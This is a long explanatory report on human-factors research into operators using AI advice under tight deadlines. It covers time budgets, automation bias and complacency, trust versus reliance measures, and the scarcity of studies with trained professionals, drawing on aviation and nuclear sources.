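# Human-factors research on AI in time-critical systems: what has been studied, what is missing, and what safety practitioners need to know

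## What counts as a time-critical system, and what do human-factors studies measure?

Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment, procedures and other people, and engineers and regulators use its findings to design and assess systems. The Australian Psychological Society lists aviation, medicine, the military and space exploration as workplaces where an error can have extremely serious consequences. Some equipment in these workplaces now uses artificial intelligence (AI) to give advice. For example, a program suggests a new heading to an air traffic controller, or alerts an emergency dispatcher that a caller is probably describing a cardiac arrest. The operator, the trained person who acts on the output, can accept the advice, reject it or look for more evidence, but in many of these jobs there is very little time to look.

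### Safety-critical and time-critical

A system is time-critical when a correct action taken after a deadline of seconds or minutes is as bad, or nearly as bad, as a wrong one. The term "safety-critical" refers to the stakes of a task, whatever its deadline.

A radiologist reading routine scans does safety-critical work, since a missed tumour can kill. But if the radiologist doubts the software's reading, there is time to open last year's scan, ask a colleague, or return to the case later. When a trauma team has the same doubt about a patient who is bleeding internally, every minute spent confirming the source of the bleeding delays treatment, and a correct diagnosis can come too late to help.

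The boundary is not sharp. A suspected stroke on the radiologist's list has a deadline too, so "time-critical" describes a task, not a profession or a piece of software. "Nearly so" also covers a wide range of cases. For example, an air traffic controller who separates two aircraft ten seconds late has broken a safety rule but usually hasn't caused a collision. The distinction still matters because it changes how much a safeguard helps. A second look almost always makes the result safer in the reading room, but in the trauma bay it uses up time needed for treatment. Human review of the output can't be counted as a safeguard there until someone has shown that it can be finished before the deadline.

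### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first available sign of a problem and the last moment when action can still help. Within it, an operator with an AI adviser has to notice the problem, read the AI output, check it against other information, decide, and act.

Nuclear regulators have done this kind of accounting for decades. In its IDHEAS method for estimating how often plant crews fail, the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has analysts add the time a crew needs for diagnosis to the time it needs for execution, walking included, and compare the sum with the time available. If the response obviously does not fit, the analyst leaves it out of the risk model or sets its probability of failure to 1.0. In closer cases both times vary, from crew to crew and from accident to accident, so the method treats each as a distribution and splits the human error probability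 (HEP) in two:

$$\text{HEP} = P_t + P_c$$

$P_t$ is the probability that the time available is shorter than the time required, even for a crew that follows its procedures correctly. $P_c$ is the probability of failing for any other reason.

The feeling of being rushed goes into $P_c$, because people can feel rushed and make errors even when they have enough time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, describes how such stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, delay decisions or rely too heavily on rules of thumb. Training may help with these effects, but it helps much less when an operator's steps take longer than the time available.

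A time budget should count reading separately, because people take in an alarm tone almost instantly but need time to receive and understand a sentence of advice. *Timing the Message* (2025) presents a method for choosing when to send a spoken or written notification and how much to put in it, based on the length of the message, the delay in comprehension and the response that follows. The method outperformed others that assumed instant human reactions or counted only delivery time. The test used language models in place of human readers, so the results support counting reading time but don't establish how many seconds to allow.

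An invented example shows how the arithmetic affects oversight. Two aircraft will come dangerously close in 90 seconds, and an AI system proposes a turn. The decision itself is assumed to take no time.

| Step | Check, then act | Follow unchecked | Ignore the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Read the advice | 8 s | 8 s | – |
| Check it against other information | 45 s | – | – |
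| Act | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Total | 103 s | 58 s | 50 s |
| Against a budget of 90 s | 13 s too long | 32 s to spare | 40 s to spare |

The controller has time to follow the advice or ignore it, but not to check it. Ignoring it leaves less spare time than the table suggests, because the controller must use those 40 seconds to find another solution. A real controller might manage a partial check, such as a glance at one aircraft's altitude. For a complete check to fit, the designers would have to shorten it to 32 seconds or deliver the warning 13 seconds earlier.

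Measured time budgets can be shorter than this. European control centres use short-term conflict alert, software that compares aircraft tracks and warns the controller when two aircraft are getting too close. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, describe warnings of up to two minutes. Where the geometry of the encounter permits, the guidelines require the warning to leave enough time for every step from the controller recognising the alert to the aircraft completing its manoeuvre. The controller has to work out a solution, give the instruction and listen to the pilot's read-back, and the crew has to accept the instruction and reconfigure the aircraft before it can start the manoeuvre.

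Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, measured how long those steps take in practice. They analysed 180 European occurrences in which a conflict alert or an airborne collision-avoidance system had gone off. The alert came on average 26 seconds before the aircraft lost their required separation in en-route airspace, and 20 seconds before in approach airspace. Controllers issued the first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and pilots began to respond about 10 seconds after that. Adding these averages gives a rough estimate that the first aircraft responds some 6 seconds before separation is lost en route, and at about the moment of loss in approach. Controllers often instructed the second aircraft too, another 10 seconds later. A 45-second check would take longer than the average warning time in either airspace. Aveneau and colleagues warn that the sample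 leans towards serious incidents, and warning times varied widely, so a typical alert may well leave more time.

In NUREG-1852, its 2007 guidance on what plant staff must do by hand during a fire, the NRC asks for timed demonstrations of these actions, plus extra time so that people can recover from an initial error. The NRC also wants the extra time because crews differ and a demonstration lacks the smoke, the noise and some of the stress of a real fire. Where people cannot meet the deadline, the remaining option is automatic actuation, in which the equipment acts by itself. The NRC's *Item B-17*, an issue that dates from 1978, was an effort to set a time criterion for operator actions that would determine when automatic actuation is necessary.

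### How operators go wrong with automated help

An operator who has time to check a system's advice or condition may still not do so. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), a paper on digital assistants in aviation, distinguishes two forms of this failure. Automation bias is following a system's advice instead of checking other available information. For example, a dispatcher might send a basic ambulance because the software rated the call as minor, without asking whether the patient is breathing normally. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than its failures require, as when a plant operator looks once an hour at a regulator whose faults need an answer within ten minutes. A louder alarm might help the plant operator but would do little for the dispatcher, who saw the wrong advice and did not question it.

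Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. These are the three levels of Mica Endsley's model, which most researchers use. A controller reaches the first by seeing two aircraft at the same altitude, the second by understanding that their paths cross, and the third by expecting them to be too close in 90 seconds. The idea came from aviation, but Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, counted more studies on driving (600) and health care (572) than on aviation (428). An alert does not always restore awareness. EUROCONTROL cautions that a controller may overlook an alert, or fail to see the reason for it, for the same reasons they missed the conflict.

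People who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it are slow to detect that something is wrong and slow to work out what it is. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, a pilot whose autopilot disconnects takes a moment to notice that the aircraft is banking, and longer to find out why. The delay lengthens both the noticing and checking steps of the time budget, just when the automation has failed. This difficulty underlies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people the hardest part of the job.

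Workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person, and both too much (overload) and too little (underload) can impair performance. A dispatcher with three callers waiting may have no attention left for a software warning, and an operator who has watched a steady plant for six hours may struggle to concentrate on the screen. Interruptions, including AI messages that arrive during another task, add to overload. The Australian Psychological Society cites evidence that, for people who work with complex displays, such as en-route air traffic controllers, an interruption can disrupt performance for several minutes after it ends, which is longer than many deadlines in time-critical systems.

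The last two terms, over-reliance and under-reliance, describe results. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a physician gives a drug that the software recommended and the patient is allergic to it. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a controller dismisses a true conflict warning because the previous five were false. Older writing on automation calls roughly the same things "misuse" and "disuse". Neither term necessarily implies carelessness. The controller with 90 seconds who follows a wrong proposal unchecked has over-relied by definition, even though there was no time to check it. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, and a short deadline can be another.

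### Rules, learned models and language models

Most of these concepts were developed for rule-based automation. Engineers set the thresholds for conflict alert, for example, so they can say in advance where it will perform badly, such as when an aircraft makes a sudden, unexpected manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL wants controllers trained on those situations. A learned system gets its behaviour from data, so nobody has written down the rule by which it flags a scan, for example. It performs badly where the training data were sparse, and the operator usually has no way of knowing where that is. A language model is a learned system that produces text. It can answer nearly any question fluently, but its fluency is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues suggest that over-reliance and confusion may become harder to solve as systems become less predictable. How far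 the older findings apply to AI is a separate empirical question.

### What the studies measure

Serious errors are rare in real operations, and no one is allowed to provoke them there. Researchers therefore build human-in-the-loop simulations, in which people perform a task in real time while the experimenter controls what goes wrong. These range from simplified "microworlds" on a desktop computer to full cockpit simulators.

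The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases that end in the right decision. Studies can measure it for the AI alone, the operator alone, or the two together, but only joint performance describes the system that goes into service. Response time is measured from the first sign of a problem, or from the alert, to the operator's action.

Catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the operator detects and corrects before the deadline. To measure it, the experimenter has to know which outputs were wrong, which is often unclear from recordings of live operations. In the occurrences that Aveneau and colleagues studied, controllers did not react to 14% of conflict alerts. They may have missed real conflicts in some cases and rightly ignored needless alerts in others, but the percentage does not distinguish the two. A simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter plants the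 errors. However, good systems make few errors, so a session of reasonable length has to include more than the operator would see at work, which may lead the operator to check more than usual.

Eye tracking records where operators look and for how long. Fang and colleagues report that experienced drivers look longer than novices at crucial information and spend less time on redundant information. When an AI gives advice, eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at the independent source before accepting the advice, but not whether the operator understood what was there. For example, a half-second glance at an altitude readout might or might not be a real check.

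Researchers commonly measure situation awareness in three ways, each of which has a drawback when the task has a deadline. With a freeze probe, the experimenter pauses the simulation to ask the operator what was happening, which also suspends the deadline. With real-time probes, the operator answers questions during the task, which uses up some of the time available for it. Self-ratings after the session take no time from the task, but they rely on people judging how much they noticed when they do not know what they missed.

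Questionnaires also supply most of the data on workload and trust. The questionnaire in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) is fairly typical. Participants played a command game with two AI advisers and had 30 seconds for each decision. At the end, they rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5 and the mental demand from 1 to 10, and said whether 30 seconds had been too short, reasonable or more than enough. Such answers are easy to collect and useful for finding out what participants disliked. But each answer covers a whole session, so it doesn't show what the participant did on the one occasion when the advice was wrong.

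### Why a trust score cannot stand in for behaviour

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and they argue that a person can have either trust or reliance without the other. People can trust a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them. They can also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as a controller does when there is no time to check its advice.

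Suppose an AI system gives each of two operators 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, and both operators later rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5. The first accepts everything and so gets 90 cases right. The second catches and corrects 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 8 pieces of good advice, and so also gets 90 right. The operators have the same trust rating and accuracy, but the first has a catch rate of zero and the second has a catch rate of 80%. If the 10 wrong pieces of advice would put two aircraft on the same path, the operators are not equally safe.

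Accuracy was nevertheless the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which includes agreement with its mistakes. More informative designs record the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer for each case. Researchers can then calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. A good operator scores high on both. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

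Researchers have not settled on a definition of over-reliance. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI's advice is also wrong, and the person keeps the wrong answer. This is over-reliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, but not under the newer view, because the advice changed nothing. The formula in their appendix is narrower still, counting only cases in which the advice turned a correct first answer into an incorrect one. Two studies can therefore both report over-reliance of 30% but measure different things, so anyone who compares such figures has to check what each study counted.

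The designs that separate good reliance from bad also require an unaided first answer, which a time-critical task may not allow. In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered alone, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. An unaided first answer takes about as much time as a check, and the controller with 90 seconds has time for neither. The participants in 20 of the studies were lay people or crowd workers, and the tasks included judging hotel reviews and classifying birds.

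These limits restrict what can be concluded from the review. Raees and Papangelis did not pool correlations between trust scores and behaviour, so their work does not show that the two are unrelated, and among trained crews they may move together to some degree. It does show that trust scores don't measure what matters most, which is whether people accepted the advice when it was right and refused it when it was wrong. Trust scores are still useful as a warning. EUROCONTROL notes that controllers' use of conflict alert depends on their trust in it, and it treats mistrust and complacency as equally undesirable, so a low score can warn a manager that operators are about to stop heeding the system. Evidence that operators would catch a wrong output in time has to come from observing them face one under time pressure.

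## How much research is there, and why is there not more?

A safety practitioner who wants to know how often controllers, dispatchers or physicians catch an AI system's mistakes in time can start with systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers search databases with fixed terms, discard every study that fails written criteria, and report how many remain. Several reviews cover people working with AI, and they include between 24 and 133 studies each. The reviewers mostly did not count how many studies combined trained operators, a working AI system and a real deadline, so readers have to infer this from what the reviewers did record.

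### The counts

Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, searched four scientific databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2011 and 20 April 2023. They found 640 records, read 144 papers in full and kept 24. Each study had to be empirical, concern an industry in which failure can kill people or do serious damage, and involve the system's intended users. All 24 were published in 2019 or later. Seventeen were about health care, and no other industry had more than three.

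The review does not report deadlines, but its descriptions suggest that about six of the AI systems worked in real time. Three concerned automated driving, one switched control of a robot between an operator and software, one helped an operator direct a swarm of small drones in a rescue scenario, and one warned highway workers about approaching vehicles. Most of the others did slower work, such as reading tissue slides or supporting online therapy. None of the 24 concerned a cockpit, an air traffic control centre or an emergency dispatch room.

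Bach and colleagues also rated each system's maturity by technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9. A "relevant environment" on this scale is one that resembles the place of use, such as a realistic simulator for an air traffic tool.

| Level | Meaning | Systems in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Proven in its operational environment | 0 |
| 8 | Complete and qualified | 4 |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in its operational environment | 0 |
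| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | 1 |
| 4 | Validated in a laboratory | 11 |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | 5 |
| 1–2 | Basic principles observed, or concept formulated | 0 |

Sixteen of the 24 systems had therefore not progressed beyond the laboratory. The reviewers estimated the levels themselves because none of the papers reported one, and they chose the lower level when two seemed possible.

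Even the four systems at level 8 provide little evidence about deadlines. They were a Telegram chatbot that trained construction workers to notice hazards, a calculator that recommends how much blood to transfuse, the social robot Pepper, which led older people through an exercise session, and DoctorBot, a self-diagnosis program for patients. Only the blood calculator seems likely to be used under a deadline of minutes, and its study consisted of interviews with ten clinicians about their views of it. A readiness level describes only the technology, so a product can be fully qualified even if no one has measured how well people perform with it.

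*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) covers 76 empirical studies, three times as many, but its copyright date is 2020, so the count includes nothing later. A study qualified if people and at least one autonomous agent depended on each other to reach a common goal, and if the agent had its own role and some freedom to act. To count, an agent had to reach at least level 5 on a well-known ten-level scale of automation, which runs from manual control to a computer that acts alone and ignores the human. At level 5, the agent proposes an action and carries it out once the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action, so the design itself sets a time budget. Conflict alert, which warns a controller but proposes nothing, falls below level 5, as does much of the automation that people in time-critical jobs have used for decades.

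Most of these studies took place in laboratories. O'Neill's slides about the review, *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, list as a limitation that "all research is laboratory based" and used ad hoc student teams on simulated tasks with limited consequences. The same line mentions "few empirical field studies", so "all" may be a slight overstatement. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares a dozen earlier ones, describes the 76 studies as mostly laboratory-based, with limited real-world applicability. The slides give no count of the studies that used working agents or deadlines.

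The newest large count of studies is *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, May 2026), which searched five databases for experiments on human-AI teaming or collaboration published between January 2015 and August 2025. It started with 1,084 records, added eight studies from reference lists, and kept 104. Aviation, military and defence work made up 12% of the studies, emergency response and public safety 11%, and health care 9%, so about a third concerned fields where deadlines of minutes are common. Another 19% concerned games, and 22% belonged to no particular industry.

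A study's field is a poor guide to who took part or what they did. For example, two of the 104 studies used the same experimental platform, CAJA, but Kargarnovin and colleagues filed one under health care and the other under gaming. Their list gives each study's year, country, article type, topic and field, but has no column for professional participants, working AI or deadlines. They also did not appraise the quality of individual studies, because the designs differed too much for a single scoring method, so a weak simulator experiment counts the same as a careful one.

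Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi (2025), in *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies*, looked for studies of systems that use machine learning to help soldiers, police officers and border guards understand a situation. In August and September 2024 they used a university library to search for open-access journal articles in English, and they kept 39 of the 724 records they found. Their criteria excluded transport and process control, so the review leaves out drivers and plant operators.

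Salmela and colleagues then analysed the articles mainly by counting words. For example, "sensor" appeared 170 times in the articles from 2017 to 2020 and 407 times in those from 2021 to 2024. They take this as a sign that researchers increasingly recognise how much situation awareness depends on sensor data. But word counts can't show whether the participants were serving officers or students, whether they had to respond in time, or whether the AI worked.

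| Review | Search ended | Studies kept | Professionals | Working AI | Real deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | April 2023 | 24 of 640 records | Most users were experts in their field; no exact count | All had at least a proof of concept | Not reported; about six systems ran in real time |
| O'Neill and colleagues | By 2020 | 76 | Student teams, with few field studies | No count in O'Neill's slides | No count in O'Neill's slides |
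| Kargarnovin and colleagues | August 2025 | 104 of 1,084 records | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Salmela and colleagues | September 2024 | 39 of 724 records | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Adding up the reviews' totals could count some studies more than once, because the reviews overlap in period and subject. Raees and Papangelis (2026) report that the participants in nearly every experiment they reviewed were lay people or crowd workers.

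### Professionals gave opinions and students gave results

Most participants in the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed were pathologists, radiologists, robot operators or others who knew the work, but the studies were small, with between 4 and 129 participants and an average of 27. Sixteen of the 24 studies relied only on what the reviewers class as subjective measures, such as ratings of trust, perceived workload and preferences. Seven combined these with objective measures, such as completion time or heart rate, and one used only an objective measure, eye movement.

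The figure of 16 may be slightly too high. It appears to include a study of four radiologists that examined how AI assistance affected their sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they identified) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared), which most researchers would call objective measures. Even so, most of the evidence is opinion, which can mislead. In the drone-swarm study, operators found a physical control device more demanding than a digital one, but their heart rates showed no extra load. Bach and colleagues also cite an experiment outside their sample in which the AI designs that people liked and trusted most led to the worst decisions.

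The 76 studies of human–autonomy teams have nearly the reverse emphasis. According to O'Neill, 70 of them measured team or individual performance, 39 measured workload, 24 measured trust and 23 measured situation awareness. Teams with an autonomous agent tended to do worse than teams made up only of people, and agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Training people and agents to work as a team consistently helped. But these findings come mostly from students, who had little to lose if the simulated mission failed.

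A practitioner can't simply assume that the results from one set of studies apply to the skilled people in the other. Bach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot meant to help people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication. Tests with students went mostly well. When patients tried the robot, they found that it sorted pills in a different order from the one they used at home, and some had concerns about its speech, shape and size. The students had no such routine for the robot to disrupt. Similarly, a study with students can't show how an AI adviser would fit an experienced controller's routines.

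Two studies in the same review did measure how long professionals took, with opposite results. Pathologists worked 35% more efficiently with one AI tool, but took 1 minute 17 seconds longer with another because they had to interpret and verify its output. An extra 77 seconds somewhat reduces productivity in a pathology laboratory, but it would use up most of the 90 seconds that the hypothetical controller in the previous section had in total.

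Most of this work also omits long-term use. Bach and colleagues found that studies typically cover a single encounter or a short period, and Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams over time. An operator who has used a reliable AI adviser for two years may check its advice much less than someone who started using it that morning, and a one-day study would miss that change.

### Is the research really "limited"?

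Bach and colleagues call research on human-AI interaction in safety-critical industries "limited, fragmented, and inconsistent". As evidence of a gap, they point out that only 3.75% of the records they found met their criteria. This is weak evidence, since the percentage depends mostly on how broad the search was.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, kept an even smaller share, about 2% of some 6,000 papers, but that still left 133 studies. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of how people control groups of drones, was undertaken partly out of concern that human-factors research on the subject was lacking. It kept 55 of 143 articles, or 38%. Its share was higher because its search was narrower, not because drone swarms are better studied than all other kinds of human-agent teamwork combined.

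Search terms also affect how much research a review finds. Bach and colleagues' search required each record to contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so a simulator study of "decision support for en-route controllers" might not have appeared, even if the software learned from data. They also left out reports published outside journals and conferences, and the PASS measurements of conflict alerts in European airspace were published in such a report. These limits may help explain why their 24 studies include no pilots or controllers, while *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review, describes aviation's literature on human-only and human-autonomy teams as "extensive".

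Some researchers therefore say the field is not starting from nothing. O'Neill and colleagues describe the literature on human–automation interaction as vast. They cite Mica Endsley, who argued in 2017 that human–automation researchers had already done much of the work relevant to autonomous systems over the previous 40 years. Practitioners also have knowledge to draw on, such as the NRC's methods for timing plant crews. *Safety in Context* (2025), the National Academies' proceedings of a June 2024 workshop, reports that Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested building AI risk management on established approaches such as those of nuclear safety.

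Some evidence also supports the complaint that newer work neglects this older research. Wang and colleagues write that many studies of human-agent teams lack a coherent theory and take their questions mainly from the researchers' intuition. O'Neill and colleagues call the choice of variables in the field haphazard. Neither remark proves that anyone ignored a particular older finding, and sometimes there is a good reason to set one aside. O'Neill and colleagues say that only part of the automation literature applies directly to teams with autonomous agents.

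The two positions are compatible because they concern different bodies of research. There is a great deal of research on people who supervise automation, and something is known about how they fail. Studies in which trained people face a learned system's errors under a real deadline seem to be scarce. This is an inference from what the reviews contain, such as six real-time systems out of 24 and no system proven in operation. The reviews did not set out to count such studies, so a dedicated search of aviation, military and nuclear reports could find more.

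### How the research communities separated

The split has a long history. Human-factors researchers first asked which tasks to give to machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and in 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the original version of the ten-level scale of automation. O'Neill and colleagues trace the idea of the computer as a team member to the 1990s. A 1991 NASA report described an operator and an intelligent system as a team that actively cooperates. The name "human–autonomy teaming" became common only in the second half of the 2010s. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a separate review with the same main title as O'Neill and colleagues' review, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) still described researchers as "beginning to transition" to human–autonomy teaming from human–automation interaction.

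Machine-learning researchers can test their systems without any operators. They run a model on cases with known answers and calculate scores such as accuracy, precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). This is quick, other teams can repeat it exactly, and it is a sensible way to improve models. But nobody in such a test has to read the output, decide whether to trust it or act on it.

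The reviews give a rough idea of how far apart the communities are. Salmela and colleagues found 135 relevant articles, but discarded 95 that reported how well the model performed without assessing how people interacted with it. Wang and colleagues left large AI conferences such as NeurIPS and AAAI out of their search because many of the relevant papers there lack solid experiments with human participants. They found papers from those conferences only by following references.

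Wang and colleagues searched the journals and conferences of human-computer interaction, a third research community, which does test people. Its studies cover subjects such as programming, creative work and games as well as medicine and aviation, so many of them involve no deadline.

The separate research communities also use different terms. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review from 2023, describes overlapping terms that combine a word for the kind of contact (interaction, cooperation, collaboration, teaming) with a word for the technology (machine, automation, autonomy, robot, AI). Of the 24 papers in Bach and colleagues' review, 13 used "interaction", "collaboration" or both, and seven had no term for the contact between people and AI. This makes research harder to find and compare. A search for only "human-AI teaming" will miss most human-factors findings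 published under "automation".

### Causes that sources document

Few evaluations of AI include the operator, and the best-documented reason is that AI and human-factors researchers work in separate communities. This does not fully explain the gap, because human-factors researchers could have tested learned systems themselves, although they would have needed access to the models and often to the people who built them.

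There is also evidence that developers involve users late. Bach and colleagues write that developers usually work away from users and even from interface designers, and that user testing most often happens only once development is complete. By then, the team has already fixed the form of the output and when it appears, so a finding that operators need ten more seconds is hard to act on. It is a modest inference that late involvement also reduces the number of studies, since it shortens the period in which anyone would run one.

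At the June 2024 workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University gave an example of one obstacle. Some data scientists who worked closely with users had less authority than others on their team, so they had to compromise on analytical practices they considered important. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, recommended involving workers early so that systems suit employees as well as employers. The National Academies present these as the experts' own accounts, which are evidence that the problem occurs but not of how common it is.

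Two thirds of the 24 studies involved users when the system was only a laboratory prototype or a proof of concept. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because Bach and colleagues included only studies that involved users. Their sample therefore can't show how many developers leave users out.

Research has partly documented the effect of constant change in AI systems. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the workshop that AI has to be updated continuously and that no one should assume a system built for one context will work in another. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments on the CAJA platform in which updates that made the AI more accurate could still lower the joint performance of person and AI, because people no longer knew when to expect its errors. A study of last year's model may not describe how well people perform with this year's, even if the new model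 is better.

Publication adds to the delay. Kargarnovin and colleagues' review came out nine months after their search ended in August 2025. The studies in it were older still, since researchers had to recruit participants, run the sessions and get through peer review. Some researchers may plausibly avoid expensive simulator experiments because the model will be obsolete before the results appear, but none of the reviews or workshop speakers provides evidence of this.

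### Causes that remain conjecture

The most obvious possible reason there is not more research is that professionals and simulators are hard to get access to. A controller who spends a day in an experiment can't work a shift that day, and training usually takes priority over research for time on a full simulator. The small samples in Bach and colleagues' review and the student teams in O'Neill and colleagues' review fit this explanation, but they could also have other causes. Interview studies need few participants anyway, and students are convenient for universities to recruit whether or not professionals are available. Settling the question would require asking researchers which studies they planned and then abandoned, and why.

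Field evidence on whether operators catch a system's errors is hard to obtain because failures are rare. If a good system gives wrong advice once in several thousand cases, a field trial may end before any operator has had an error to catch. (The second-to-last part of this report covers how many cases a study would need.) In a simulator, the experimenter plants the errors, so rarity may explain the shortage of field studies but not the shortage of simulator studies.

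Secrecy, unlike the other explanations, would hide research without necessarily preventing it. Armed forces may test AI advice on their own crews and classify the results, and a company has little reason to publish a trial in which its customers missed the software's errors. Outsiders don't know how much of this work exists. Even where it isn't secret, the reviews would miss much of it, because Bach and colleagues excluded reports that didn't appear in journals or conferences, and Salmela and colleagues accepted only open-access journal articles. A practitioner inside an air force, an air navigation service or a manufacturer may have access to trials that aren't counted in any of these totals.

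## How far do findings on older automation apply to AI?

Few studies have tested how trained operators respond to a machine-learning system's errors under a real deadline, so practitioners must rely on research on older automation, such as autopilots, plant controllers and alarm systems. Some of its findings describe limits of human attention and memory, which don't depend on the software. Others describe how people responded when a particular kind of machine failed in a particular way, and AI may fail differently.

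### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't automate, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with a few actions, but an expert who has only monitored for a long time may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. The automation also tends to hand over when something is wrong with the plant, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants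 of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation quickly gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

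Monitoring is no easier. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. The plant's owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no one can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task.

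Her recommendations depend on the deadline:

- If the process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
- For failures in between, well-drilled manual responses can "buy time", but operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

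Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a few cited studies. It gives no figures for how fast skills fade or how many failures operators miss.

### The complacency experiments

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what was in effect an early catch-rate experiment. Twenty-four adults used a simplified flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice it and press a key.

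For one group, the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, the software switched between these two levels every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in both groups.

In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group whose automation had constant reliability caught significantly fewer of the faults that the software missed. The variable group's catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

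Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults. Steady automation seems to have made people complacent even when it performed poorly, although each half of the group was too small to rule out a difference.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people on a similar simulation. Complacency again appeared after about 20 minutes when the automation's reliability was constant. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people were very efficient at catching the faults that the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. This is consistent with Bainbridge, because the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as she thought a person could keep watch. It suggests that complacency depends partly on how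 people divide their attention when they are busy. That is a concern for time-critical work, in which an operator rarely has only one thing to do.

Another experiment in the 1992 report tested how well people perform when they return to manual work. Participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then resumed doing it by hand. They did not perform significantly worse than before. Ten minutes away from a task evidently does little harm, but an experiment this short can't show how years of monitoring would affect manual performance.

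### Does more automation make failure worse?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

Most of the same researchers had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of work are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given stage or covers later stages.

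The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. A tau of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
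| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |

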